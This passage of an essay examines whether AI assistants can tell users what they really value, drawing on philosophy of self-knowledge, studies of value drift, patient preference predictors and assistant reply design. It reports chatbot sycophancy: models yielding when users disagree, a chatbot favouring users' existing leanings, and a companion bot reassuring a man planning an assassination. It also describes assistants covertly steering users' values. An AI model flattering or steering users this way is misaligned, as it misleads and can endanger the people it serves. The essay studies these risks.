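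Rahman and colleagues measured the spread of people's values as well as the average. Immediately after the chat, people's value rankings had become slightly less alike, compared with those of people who had only read a text. One task later, there was no detectable difference. The rankings should have become more alike if the models that briefly moved people towards achievement and power had been moving everyone towards the same priorities.

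People did become more alike in how sharply they distinguished between values. For example, two people may both rate achievement above tradition, one by a lot and the other only slightly. One task after the chat, these differences in the strength of people's priorities, rather than their order, had shrunk relative to the reading group by about 39% of their original size. In the measure that combined strength with order, about half of the contrast between the groups arose because the people who had read the text became more varied.

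This result doesn't rule out convergence. The study had 50 people in each group, enough to detect a moderate shift in the average, but changes in spread are harder to detect. On Schwartz's circle of values, the study could reliably have detected only a narrowing of about 23 degrees or more, which is a large change to expect from one ten-minute chat. An effect too small to detect in one conversation could still make people's values more alike over hundreds of conversations.

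Models' replies are demonstrably alike, and in English they lean towards values that many people do not share, but it is still unclear how much less varied they are than people's own answers would be. Experiments also show that people's texts become more alike when they write with the same model, and that shopping agents with no instructions can concentrate on a few products. The claim that people's values become more alike is an inference from these findings. Many people with job offers, for example, may send their partners similar messages and still disagree about whether to go. The one experiment that tested the claim directly found that participants shifted in the same direction rather than becoming more alike.

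## Whether anyone else can say what a person values

Suppose the assistant tells the person with the job offer, "You want to go, and you are afraid to say so." Experiments can show how often people accept such a statement and whether it changes them, but they can't settle whether anyone else could be right about what a person wants, because that depends partly on what it is to want or value something. Philosophers have defended at least four answers.

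People ordinarily have first-person authority: others take their word about what they think, feel and want. If someone says "I believe it's raining" and a friend replies "No, you don't", the friend seems not to understand how such conversations work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) separates this convention from the claims that people know their own minds more securely than they know other things, and that they know them in a way nobody else can. Few philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their own mental states. In the entry's example, Kate trusts her mother but comes to believe that she doesn't, because her therapist tells her so.

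### Wants as facts that others can read

On one view, what a person wants is a fact about them, and whoever has the best evidence is best placed to state it. Wanting something consists partly of having certain tendencies. Someone who wants lemonade will tend to go to the fridge if they think there is some in it, and to feel happy at the thought of drinking it. People can't observe all of these tendencies by looking inward for a moment, so they have to infer many of their own wants from evidence, much as they infer other people's.

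The philosopher Krista Lawlor describes Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". The thought could be a real longing or a daydream. Katherine imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves with the same mental system they use to interpret others. Katherine still has evidence that nobody else has, such as her feelings and silent thoughts, but other people may notice what she overlooks. Eric Schwitzgebel describes saying that he values family over work while leaving home early, returning late and caring more about his growing prestige than about his son's successes at school. His wife may be a better judge of his priorities than he is.

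In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose using a language model as the observer. Their system, iSAGE, would learn from material that the user selects, such as written reflections, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas. It would then describe the values this material seems to express and how they have shifted. For the person with the job offer, it might find ten years of eager messages about other cities. Giubilini and colleagues say it is uncertain whether models can do this, and the experiments on predicting choices suggest that much of a model's success comes from information about what people in general want.

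Even a correct prediction could leave the person unable to explain themselves. Suppose iSAGE correctly predicts that they want to go, and their partner asks why. They could answer that ten years of their messages point that way, but that is evidence that they want to go, not a reason for going. Richard Moran, whose *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) is the best-known criticism of this view, calls such a relation to one's own mind alienated. The person knows about the desire as a patient might know about a buried resentment that an analyst has pointed out, but can't yet express it as their own.

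A defender can reply that people can know what they want without being able to justify it. Katherine can find out that she wants another child and then think about whether she has good reasons to have one. Many people never find the reasons, and many patients struggle to explain their treatment preferences when clinicians ask. This reply seems right for tastes, since nobody needs a reason to like quiet streets. It is weaker for the move, because the person owes their partner an explanation.

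### Saying what one values as a way of deciding it

Moran builds on an observation by Gareth Evans that someone asked whether they believe there will be a third world war answers by thinking about world politics, without examining their own mind. Similarly, someone wondering whether they want to move will think about the work, the city and their partner. When they conclude "I want to go", they take a position for reasons and become answerable for it. Moran calls such a statement an avowal. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* points out that he sees the inability to avow one's own state of mind as an ethically damaging defect, not only a gap in knowledge.

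If Moran is right, an assistant can't say what a user values in the way the user can, for much the same reason that it can't make a promise for them. A friend may correctly predict that someone will promise to stay, but only that person can make the promise.

Charles Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about language. He calls humans self-interpreting animals because some of our feelings depend on how we understand them, so finding new words for a feeling can change it. Suppose the person first describes their reluctance to leave as fear and later as loyalty. They might try to overcome fear but be proud of loyalty, so the reluctance will affect them differently from then on. Taylor still thinks some descriptions fit a feeling and others distort it. Giubilini and colleagues list him among the philosophers who think people discover their true selves, though they add that his account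 also leaves room for people to create them.

This view also implies that behaviour alone can't settle what a person values. Schwitzgebel may work late because he values work more than his family, or he may value his family more and be failing to live up to it. To find out which, he has to consider whether he regards the late evenings as a failing, and his wife can press him on whether he means it. An assistant that infers from years of overtime that a user puts work first might be mistaking a lapse for a value.

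Critics of Evans's method object that thinking about a question may produce a new opinion instead of revealing the old one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what they believed before they were asked. But Moran and Taylor would expect this of someone who is making up their mind, and it fits the evidence that people construct many of their preferences while answering.

Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defends the idea that people know their own attitudes through evidence, against the charge that this makes them mere observers of their own minds. One could accept that only the person can decide to leave and still treat whether they have decided as a question of fact. Someone who announces that they are leaving but never books a van may not have decided to leave.

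A more everyday objection is that friends and therapists often put our values into words, and we are glad when they do. If only the person can say what they value, it is hard to see what friends and therapists contribute. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, argues that people form the stories they tell about themselves largely in conversation. Her sister, for example, will confirm that Osler is a bossy older sister, but would doubt her if she claimed to be a quiet one.

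One answer is that other people can offer words for the person to adopt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Léa Salje argues that some thoughts first come to us in a form we can't fully grasp, and that we come to understand them by trying to put them into words. If a friend says "It sounds as if you feel you'd be abandoning him" and the person replies "Yes, that's it", the person has made an avowal in the friend's words, even if the commitment can't come from the friend. However, a "yes" may be much less than an avowal, since people in the choice blindness experiments often let false statements about themselves stand.

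### How a chatbot differs from a friend

Osler thinks chatbots can take part in this kind of conversation too. If she tells Claude about a bad day at work and it replies that she was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation, it has offered her an interpretation she might not have reached alone. She sees two opposite dangers in this.

One is that users give chatbots too much authority. Osler borrows the term "narrative deference" from Eleanor Byrne, who uses it for cases where a person lets someone else have the authoritative say about an experience central to her own life story, as can happen when illness or trauma has damaged her memory. A chatbot wasn't present at the events, but it talks like a person and seems as impartial as a machine. Osler suspects that this combination leads people to trust its interpretations too readily.

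The other danger is that users have too much control. They can get a chatbot to confirm almost any flattering story by choosing what to tell it and how to prompt it, and then mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. Osler's extreme case is Jaswant Chail, who believed he was a trained assassin and was later diagnosed with psychosis. His chatbot companion reassured him of his abilities before he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. The danger is much milder for the person with the job offer. If they have described their partner as timid, the assistant may well agree that the partner is holding them back, while a friend who knows the partner might object.

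Friends and family don't always describe a person better than an assistant does. Osler points out that relatives can keep bringing up childhood mistakes, and a malicious partner can discourage someone from seeing themselves as independent. A person whose partner has always called them "not really a career person" might get a fairer description from an assistant that has never met either of them. On Moran's account, though, the person would still have to decide whether to stand by that description.

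### Endorsement and the history of a value

People can want something and wish they didn't. In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One is content with his craving, while the other wishes it didn't move him to act. Frankfurt concludes that a desire is someone's own, in the sense that matters, when they endorse it. The person with the job offer may want the senior title and dislike themselves for caring about titles. If the assistant tells them "You want the status", it may describe a desire correctly but miss what they value.

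John Christman, unlike Frankfurt, thinks it matters where a desire came from. On his account, roughly, a value is a person's own if they would not want to disown it after reflecting on how they came to hold it, provided that nothing distorts this reflection. Suppose a conversation leaves the person keener on the job, and they later learn that the assistant wrote three paragraphs about their career and one about their relationship. The keenness passes Christman's test if they respond, "Fair enough, I'd been avoiding the subject of my career," and fails if they respond, "Then I don't trust what I decided."

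Sharma and colleagues raise a similar concern about what they call inauthentic value judgments. They describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows the facts and believes that the forest matters, but in conversation an assistant presses them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Sharma and colleagues would object just as much if the assistant had pressed them the other way. They add that such effects can compound, because people who act on values that aren't theirs end up in situations that reflect those values. Someone who moves for the sake of a career will soon have colleagues and a routine that make the career matter more to them, and a year later they may sincerely endorse the move.

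The main difficulty for this view is that effective manipulation can also produce the endorsement. The people who kept their shifted opinions after learning that their autocomplete was biased might seem to pass Christman's test, but most participants didn't believe the tool had influenced them, so they may never have reflected on how they came to hold those opinions.

A defender can ask for better reflection, in which the person reconsiders the move a few weeks later, away from the assistant, with someone who will argue for staying. This would catch some manipulation, but no one reflects from a neutral position. Everyone judges their values partly by other values they got from parents and friends, and there is no agreed way to tell influences that distort reflection from those that inform it. The test works best in clear cases, such as when a sentence persuades a user only as long as they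 don't know why the assistant wrote it. The resulting view then isn't theirs in Christman's sense.

### Taking someone else's word for it

Paulina Sliwa argues in a 2012 defence of moral testimony that people may rely on others for answers to moral questions, as they often do for facts. Asking a friend what would be right is common and often sensible, especially for someone whose interests may be clouding their judgment. The person with the job offer would like the money, so they have reason to distrust their feeling that their partner will soon adjust, and to ask somebody with nothing at stake.

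Alison Hills disagrees. In her best-known example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she lacks what Hills calls moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and work out what follows in similar cases.

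Sliwa and Hills write about what is right, not what a particular person values. Whether it would be wrong to leave after promising to stay is a moral question, and an adviser might know the answer better than the person does. But answering "What matters most to me?" takes evidence about the person or a decision by them, and moral expertise provides neither. Still, people who ask what they really want are sometimes asking what is worth wanting. Someone who wonders whether to care less about promotion may be hoping for wisdom about careers in general, and it seems reasonable to want that from somebody wiser.

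Still, a value that a person holds on trust may not help them with the next decision. Suppose the assistant says that closeness should come before advancement, and the person turns the job down. A year later, their employer offers them a post with a lot of travel but no move, and their partner gets an offer abroad. "Closeness before advancement" doesn't settle how much travel is too much, or whose advancement counts. If the person had worked out why closeness mattered to them, they might be able to apply those reasons to the new choice, but because they took the value on trust, they will probably have to ask the assistant again.

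*Rage against the authority machines* applies this kind of criticism to "authority machines", AI advisers that issue moral verdicts for people to defer to, including those that start from principles the user has chosen. One of its objections is that a person who defers to such a system fails to do their part as a member of the moral community. When the partner asks "Why did you stay?", they want the person's own answer, and "the assistant thought it best" would hurt even if the advice was good.

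A defender of Sliwa can reply that understanding is worth having, but that lacking it doesn't excuse acting on a worse judgment. Someone who can't see why they should keep a promise should still keep it. Understanding may also come from acting. Giubilini and colleagues quote Aristotle's remark that people become just by doing just actions, and someone who stays on a friend's advice may learn why the advice was right by staying. This reply is convincing for a single hard decision, but less convincing for someone who asks for advice every week and never has to work anything out.

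Deferring to an adviser also makes sense only if the adviser deserves it. A good friend has a record we can judge and will usually stand by unwelcome advice. Most of the models Wu tested usually gave in when a user disagreed, so someone who argues a little with one may end up deferring to advice that repeats their own opinion.

### Patients who cannot speak

In all these cases, an assistant's statement can displace one that the person might have made. Some patients can no longer state their preferences. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Lack of oxygen severely damages her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly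 disagree about what she would have wanted.

In many countries, the person who decides for such a patient has to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and an ethical claim, that others should decide the same. Studies that compare relatives' guesses with patients' own answers to hypothetical cases find that relatives are wrong about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues say relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

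An earlier proposal was to survey many people about such cases and predict a patient's wishes from details such as age and gender. Critics objected that S's age and gender are not her reasons for wanting anything. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest a personalised predictor, a language model trained further on material such as the patient's emails, health records and questionnaire answers. The survey might show that most young women like S would refuse the feeding, while the personalised model might predict that S would want it.

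Moran's objection has much less force when S can no longer make the decision herself. Nobody can avow anything on her behalf, but a prediction doesn't take the decision away from her. All that remains is evidence of what she cared about while she could speak. If a model uses that evidence to predict her preferences more accurately than her family does, there is a good case for giving its prediction weight.

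Some critics reply that a machine can't appreciate S's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this of relatives. If S had recently told her husband that she would want the feeding, doctors would take his report seriously even if he didn't know why she wanted it. This is a fair answer, but the doctors would be relying on something S said. A prediction from her shopping history, which Earp and colleagues list as possible training material, is a different kind of evidence.

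Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this difference creates a dilemma. If S's records contain statements that bear on the decision, her family can read them directly and see when she wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking, information that training removes. If the records contain no such statements, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the population and still sound like S. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages and quote them with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

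The dilemma may be too simple. Many faint signs might together reveal how S felt about dependence or risk, even if none of them is a statement about treatment. A model might combine these signs better than her family could, though nobody has shown that it would. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics of the proposal, describes how the predictor might support its answer by citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. If the email were real, the predictor would be doing much of what Marchegiani's search tool does.

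The same reply reports that a prototype built with other machine-learning methods was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives. It also cites simulations of people, based on long interviews, that scored about 85%. That score is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for instance, a simulation that scored 85% would match them on 68% of questions.

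### Whether to predict the choice or the value

Earp and colleagues also take up a question from the philosopher Ben Schwan about what the tool should predict. Suppose a patient would have refused an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. A model that predicts choices would predict refusal. They think the tool should instead identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which here might well be the drug.

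This takes them from reading a patient's wants to deciding which of those wants the patient would endorse, as Frankfurt might have put it. It also makes the tool harder to test. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would choose and compare the answers with the model's predictions, roughly as Earp and colleagues recommend. But if someone refuses the drug out of fear and the model correctly sets the fear aside, the test will count the model as wrong. To score it fairly, the researchers would already have to know which refusals express a person's values, and they are building the tool to find that out.

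Patients may also care about how others reach the decision. S might have preferred her husband to decide, even if he might get it wrong. In a survey that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. This suggests that many people would accept help from a predictor, but that about a fifth might not. Earp and colleagues therefore want people to choose in advance whether doctors may use one and what material it may draw on.

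One suggestion from the debate is to use the predictor earlier, to draft a patient's instructions while the patient is well enough to correct them. This sounds safer because the patient has the last word, but the draft might displace a statement the patient could still make themselves. If patients edit a draft about tube feeding as rarely as Röttger and colleagues' writers edited their paragraphs, a patient's signature may show little more than that they didn't object to the draft.

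### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement between the four views is about facts, so experiments could bear on it.

| View | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Others may read a person's wants better than the person can | Models lose their advantage over people's own statements once researchers remove what is true of people in general |
| Saying what one values is partly deciding it | People act no differently after stating a value themselves than after reading a statement of it by someone else |
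| A value is one's own if one would endorse it knowing its history | People who fully understand how someone manipulated them keep the resulting views as often as views they got from a good argument |
| People may defer on values | People who took advice on trust handle the next similar case worse than people who worked out an answer |

None of these findings would be decisive. Hills and Sliwa could agree that advice leaves people less able to handle new cases and still disagree about whether getting the present case right is worth that loss. Moran could accept that avowals have little effect on behaviour and reply that people often fail to live up to them.

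If an assistant could predict every choice the person with the job offer would ever make, someone who thinks of wants as facts to be read would say it knew what the person wanted. Moran would say that the person still has to make up their mind, and that the prediction gives them no reason to go or to stay. Christman would ask how the person came to have the preferences behind those choices, and Sliwa could ask whether the choices were good ones. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the person should be able to expect from an answer.

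However, they may not always be talking about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pluralism as the view that people know different parts of their minds in different ways. The job offer involves several of these parts. Ten years of messages might be a better guide than the person's own prediction to whether they would be miserable on a noisy street. A wise adviser might see more clearly than they do that leaving would break a promise. But it may not be settled yet whether they will put the relationship first from now on, and if Moran is right, it won't be until they decide.

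## How an assistant should answer when asked what the user wants

The person with the job offer can't wait for philosophers to agree on who may say what somebody values. They have asked "What do I really want?", and the assistant has to reply somehow. Suppose their message describes the new job in a long paragraph and their partner's objections in half a line. The assistant could give any of these replies:

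| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "You want to take the job. You're looking for permission to go." |
| Tentative guess, with evidence | "My guess is that you lean towards going, because you wrote a paragraph about the job and half a line about your partner. But you may have found that half line harder to write. What does my guess get wrong?" |
| Considerations | "The job brings more money and a step up. Your partner would have to leave a city they like. It also matters whether you could come back, and whether your present employer would match the offer." |
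| Questions | "If your partner were happy to move, would you have said yes already? What would you miss most after a year away?" |
| Refusal | "I can't tell you what you want. Only you can know that." |

### Accuracy, influence, effort and respect

The verdict is the answer most likely to be false, because it states as fact something the assistant can only guess from one message. If the person has no settled preference yet, the verdict is wrong whichever option it names. The tentative guess uses the same limited evidence but lets the person judge it. For example, they may know that they wrote little about their partner because the subject is painful.

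The list of considerations contains no claim about what the person wants, though it can leave out something that matters to them. The questions contain no direct claim either, but the first one implies that the partner is the main obstacle. Even the refusal implies that only the person can know what they want, which some philosophers would deny.

All five replies can influence the person. The verdict and the guess act as anchors, although hedging may weaken their effect, as it did when viewers heard that a recommender was still being tested. Listing considerations can shift people's priorities for a few minutes, even when the assistant recommends nothing. The refusal adds the least influence, but a person who is still undecided when the offer expires will stay by default.

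Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured how ordinary AI advice changes choices. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with someone else. Before each decision they said which way they were leaning, and in some cases they then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chats to push people further apart.

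This is probably because even a flattering reply contained something people had not considered. A list of considerations might therefore give the person with the job offer a reason to stay, even if their message leans towards going. But the chats also made people more confident that they had chosen what was best for them. This included decisions that depended on their own preferences, where the researchers could not check whether the choices were better.

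The verdict takes the least effort to read and the questions take the most effort to answer, although people in Li and colleagues' experiment found being interviewed by a model no more demanding than writing a paragraph about their preferences. The refusal leaves the person with all the work they had before, and it respects their request least. The verdict does exactly what the person asked, while the considerations answer a slightly different question, about what the person should weigh.

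The tentative guess seems the best single reply of the five. It answers the question, shows how weak the evidence is and gives the person something to reject. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how people respond to a suggestion about their own wishes.

### Coin flips and the case for a guess

A guess can be useful even when it is wrong, because people may learn something from their reaction to it. *Catalyzing decisions* (Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder, 2019) tells the story of a law graduate choosing between two jobs. One was at a prestigious firm, with high pay and long hours, and the other paid less but had more flexible hours. Lists of pros and cons had not helped, so he tossed a coin. It came up for the prestigious firm. He noticed that he disliked the result, so he took the other job.

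The researchers think that a coin toss leads people to imagine having one of the options, which strengthens feelings that were too faint to notice. They tested this with 78 people who chose five courses of an imaginary dinner, with a coin toss before each choice. They told half to treat the toss as a suggestion and half to ignore it. The first group reported a stronger immediate feeling about which dish they preferred (3.85 against 2.10 on a seven-point scale).

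A strong feeling could still be misleading, so Jaffé and Greifeneder (2021), in *This outcome feels right!*, compared such feelings with preferences that people had stated earlier. Participants rated 50 art posters and came back one to seven weeks later to choose between pairs of them. In each pair, they had usually rated one poster one point higher than the other. Before choosing, some participants saw a coin toss suggest one of the two posters and rated how right the suggestion felt from 1 to 7. In the largest of three studies, with 114 people, suggestions that matched the earlier ratings felt 1.6 points more right than those that didn't.

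This is good evidence that the reactions reflected what people already preferred. But the coin did not help them choose. People in that study picked the poster they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with or without it. A rough calculation from the spread of their answers may explain why. Someone who knew only how right the coin's suggestion felt to a person could have named that person's higher-rated poster about two times in three. The feeling was informative, but people already had at least as much information without it. It might help more when a person is stuck, as the law graduate was, but the poster study did not test that.

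### Why an assistant is not a coin

Someone who dislikes an assistant's guess about what they want may talk themselves out of the dislike, because the guess draws on what they wrote and sounds like an informed judgment. Anchoring on the guess could then change the preference it was supposed to reveal. People don't doubt their dislike of a coin flip's result in this way, because they know the result is random.

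Even random suggestions may influence people somewhat. In a second dinner experiment, Jaffé and colleagues used a die that suggested a dish on some rolls and not on others. People said they were satisfied after 23% of the suggestions and dissatisfied after 10%. If their reactions had depended only on which dish they already preferred, random suggestions should have disappointed them about as often as they pleased them. But perhaps both dishes were usually appealing, and people did not follow the die more often than chance would predict.

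People do sometimes follow a coin on serious matters. Jaffé and colleagues describe a large field experiment in which the economist Steven Levitt had people toss a coin over an important decision in their lives. Those whose coin came down for a change were much more likely to make it than those whose coin came down against it, and they were happier six months later. The toss carried no information about which choice was better, but it influenced what these people did and, on average, seems to have done them good.

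The findings of the coin studies and the anchoring experiments are compatible. People have little reason to defer to a coin, so both pleasure and disappointment after a toss are informative. They may defer to an assistant, which makes agreement with its guess much weaker evidence, but discomfort is still a good sign that the guess is wrong. The tentative reply to the person with the job offer therefore ends with a question about what the guess gets wrong, because "Is that right?" would invite an easy yes.

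An assistant could also use the coin's method without guessing. It could suggest that the person spend one day as if they had accepted the job and the next as if they had turned it down, and notice how each day feels. This would avoid favouring either option, though the order of the days might matter. None of these studies tested either idea with an assistant.

### Getting models to leave more to the user

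Cheng and colleagues tried to make models' replies less oracular, meaning that the replies would help users reach a judgment instead of supplying one. A language model labelled each reply as oracular or not, and its labels agreed with those of two human experts nearly as well as the experts' labels agreed with each other. The researchers recognise that replies can be more or less oracular. A tentative guess, for example, offers an interpretation but leaves the judgment open.

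Their simplest method was to add a description of the user's goal to the prompt. They tested it on three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four small open models, whose internal settings anyone can change. Across the seven, telling the model that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves made replies less oracular, and telling it that the user wanted a fast, direct answer made them more oracular. Telling it that the user wanted to learn had only a slight effect.

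The researchers then had each model classify the user's goal as one of these three before replying. The commercial models chose a fast answer 49% to 58% of the time, and the small models at most 8%. Asking models to think about the user's long-term goals in general terms did not significantly reduce oracular replies. A person who has spent a week on a decision may not want a fast answer, but the assistant can't infer that from "What do I really want?" It probably could if the person added "I'd like to work this out myself."

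Cheng and colleagues also trained the four open models further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. Each of the 6,821 pairs contained an oracular reply and a preferred, less oracular one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training reduced oracular replies about as much as the prompts did.

However, the retrained models scored lower with a reward model, which stands in for human raters, and the least oracular models scored lowest. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which lowered their scores because questions are less immediately helpful. Users therefore wouldn't necessarily be worse off with these replies, but the replies may have been worse in other ways, since retraining a small model to avoid verdicts could also make it vague.

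### What raters and donors preferred

Cheng and colleagues also showed people pairs of replies, one from an original model and one from its less oracular retrained version. They recruited 200 people, kept the answers of 198, and split them into two groups. One group picked the reply they preferred, and chose the retrained model's 46% of the time. The other group picked the reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and chose the retrained model's 53% of the time.

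Small majorities therefore favoured the oracular reply at first sight and the other reply for thinking things through. These were different people, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone held both preferences. The 53% is also less certain than it looks, since each person judged ten pairs and the calculation appears to treat every judgment as independent. Even people told to think about forming their own view chose the oracular reply almost half the time. Perhaps a definite interpretation gave them something to disagree with.

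The 52 people who had donated their chat histories answered a more direct question about how an AI should respond to subjective personal questions. An equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment appealed to 24 of them, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. They had just seen charts of how often they asked for answers, and one felt "a little gross" about it, so the charts may have made them want more independence than usual. Even so, 30 of the 52 wanted at least as much direction as support for their own judgment, and a refusal would have satisfied very few of the group.

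*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found similar disagreement in a much larger group. The study analysed short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinions, and others wanted to hear unpopular views.

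In many of the descriptions, participants distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do when asked. Assistants could likewise answer "What do I really want?" cautiously by default and more bluntly for people who request it. The study can't show which default would be best, because participants were describing AI in general, and two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed.

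### What the companies' rules ask for

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. According to the announcement, models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. They should also work to understand users' goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, also lists respect for users' freedom among the things the Model Spec defines.

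These principles would forbid an assistant from serving somebody else's agenda by pushing the person towards the job, and they favour asking what the person hopes to get from moving. They don't settle whether the assistant may say "You want to go." That statement shows an understanding of the person's goals if they already wanted to go, but it may steer them if they had not decided. OpenAI's summary says models should understand the user's goals but gives no guidance for a user who is still forming them.

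Anthropic's comparable document is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Claude's new constitution* describes it as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. Anthropic uses it in training and expects it to shape Claude's behaviour directly, but warns that Claude's replies may not always match it.

That warning applies to any company's rules. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same prompts to models from several developers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most oracular, although OpenAI had already published its principle about users making their own decisions. The model may not have broken that principle, because a user can read a verdict and still decide for themselves. A rule about when a model may state a user's values as fact would be easier to test, because researchers could give models messages from undecided people and count how often the replies stated as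 fact what those people wanted.

### Whether holding back is paternalistic

An assistant that won't give a straight answer can seem paternalistic. The person with the job offer is an adult who has asked for an opinion and can ignore it. A friend who had formed a view but kept replying "What do you think?" would be irritating, and perhaps a little dishonest. More questions could also make things worse for someone like the donor who described getting "decision overwhelm" and wanting something else to take care of the decision.

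Part of the answer to this objection is that an assistant can't withhold an opinion it has no basis for forming. If the person has not formed a preference, or their message doesn't reveal one, "I can't tell from this" is true. The person asked what they really want, and an invented answer would not tell them that, even if they welcomed it. An assistant that says it can't tell is not overriding the person's choice, just as a doctor who declines to diagnose an illness from one symptom is not overriding the patient's.

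This answer fails when the assistant has a reasonable guess, because withholding the guess leaves the person less informed. Withholding it may not even reduce the assistant's influence, since the same evidence could shape which questions it asks, and the person would find that harder to notice than an open guess. So if the person says "Just tell me what you think", the assistant should give its guess and say how sure it is.

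People may ask for a verdict in the moment and later wish they hadn't, as some of the donors' resolutions suggest. This is a better reason to let people choose a default in advance than to overrule each request. When calm, a person could tell the assistant, "On big decisions, make me think before you give me your view." If the assistant later held back, it would be following the person's own instruction, which they could still cancel. The prompting experiments suggest that models would adjust their replies to such an instruction, at least when it appears alongside the question.

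### When to answer directly and when to slow down

A wrong answer about which film to watch costs an evening, while a wrong answer about the job could cost a relationship. One possible rule is that an assistant should answer directly about tastes when the choice is cheap and easy to reverse, and slow down when the choice is lasting or the answer would define who the person is. Some cases are harder than these:

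| Request | What the rule suggests | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of these films would I like?" | Pick one | Years of such picks could narrow what the person watches |
| "Which of these two names suits our daughter?" | Ask what each name means to the parents | They may like both equally and only want a tie broken |
| "Write to my partner and say how I feel" | Ask how they feel before drafting | The message is quick to write but hard to take back |
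| "Am I just not a career person?" | Ask what prompted the question | A yes costs nothing now, but the person may start to live by it |
| "The offer expires tonight. Do I want it?" | Slow down | There is little time to |

The table shows that the assistant has to consider more than the size of the decision. "Am I just not a career person?" involves no immediate decision, but a confident yes could affect many later choices. The parents' choice is lasting, but they may lose nothing by letting the assistant make it. The rule also has to allow for deadlines. If the offer expires tonight, one good question followed by a guess is more useful than advice to take a week.

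Reasonably good evidence supports answering directly when users ask about small tastes, such as which film they would like. Models predict simple choices better than chance, partly because people's tastes overlap, and a user can easily discover a mistake by watching the film. The main risk is that many people who don't state their preferences may get the same few recommendations. An assistant could reduce that risk by varying its suggestions.

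There is less evidence for slowing people down. A night's sleep might remove the brief shift that follows a neutral chat, but it would probably help less if the assistant had argued for one option. Nobody has compared how people feel a year after a lasting decision, depending on whether an assistant gave them a verdict or slowed them down. Levitt's result is a reason to doubt that delay helps, because a push towards change seems to have done people good. The person with the job offer has already gone back and forth for a week, and another delay may not help them at all.

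People may also most want a verdict in the situations where the rule would delay it. One donor reported asking AI to decide "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life", and wanting to figure things out alone once life returned to normal. One account can't show how common this is. If it is common, the slower reply should still be short, because otherwise people will go to an assistant that answers at once.

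An assistant can slow down without conducting a long interview. In *InnerPond*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives each of a person's competing wishes its own voice. They tried it with 17 young adults, each weighing two career paths. Participants worked with the AI to create inner voices, such as a dreamer or a fearful self, arranged them as lotus leaves on a pond, and had them talk to one another. The designers had first imagined a group chat where the voices would clash, but dropped it because it implied that one voice had to win.

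Some participants moved from reacting to outside pressure towards asking what fitted them. The study was a design exploration with no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool led to better decisions. The AI also wrote the voices' lines, and an eloquent "career self" could influence someone as much as a verdict would. The person with the job offer could try a simpler version by writing one paragraph as the part of them that wants to go and one as the part that wants to stay, before the assistant writes anything.

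The assistant could then give its guess, explain what in the two paragraphs supports it, and ask what it has missed. If it saves a note, it should record its question as well as the answer. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that storing both helped their model avoid repeating itself and improved its performance. Recording the question also helps the assistant judge how far to trust the answer when the preference may depend on how it asked. For example, "leaned towards moving after I asked about regret" would be more accurate than "wants to move".
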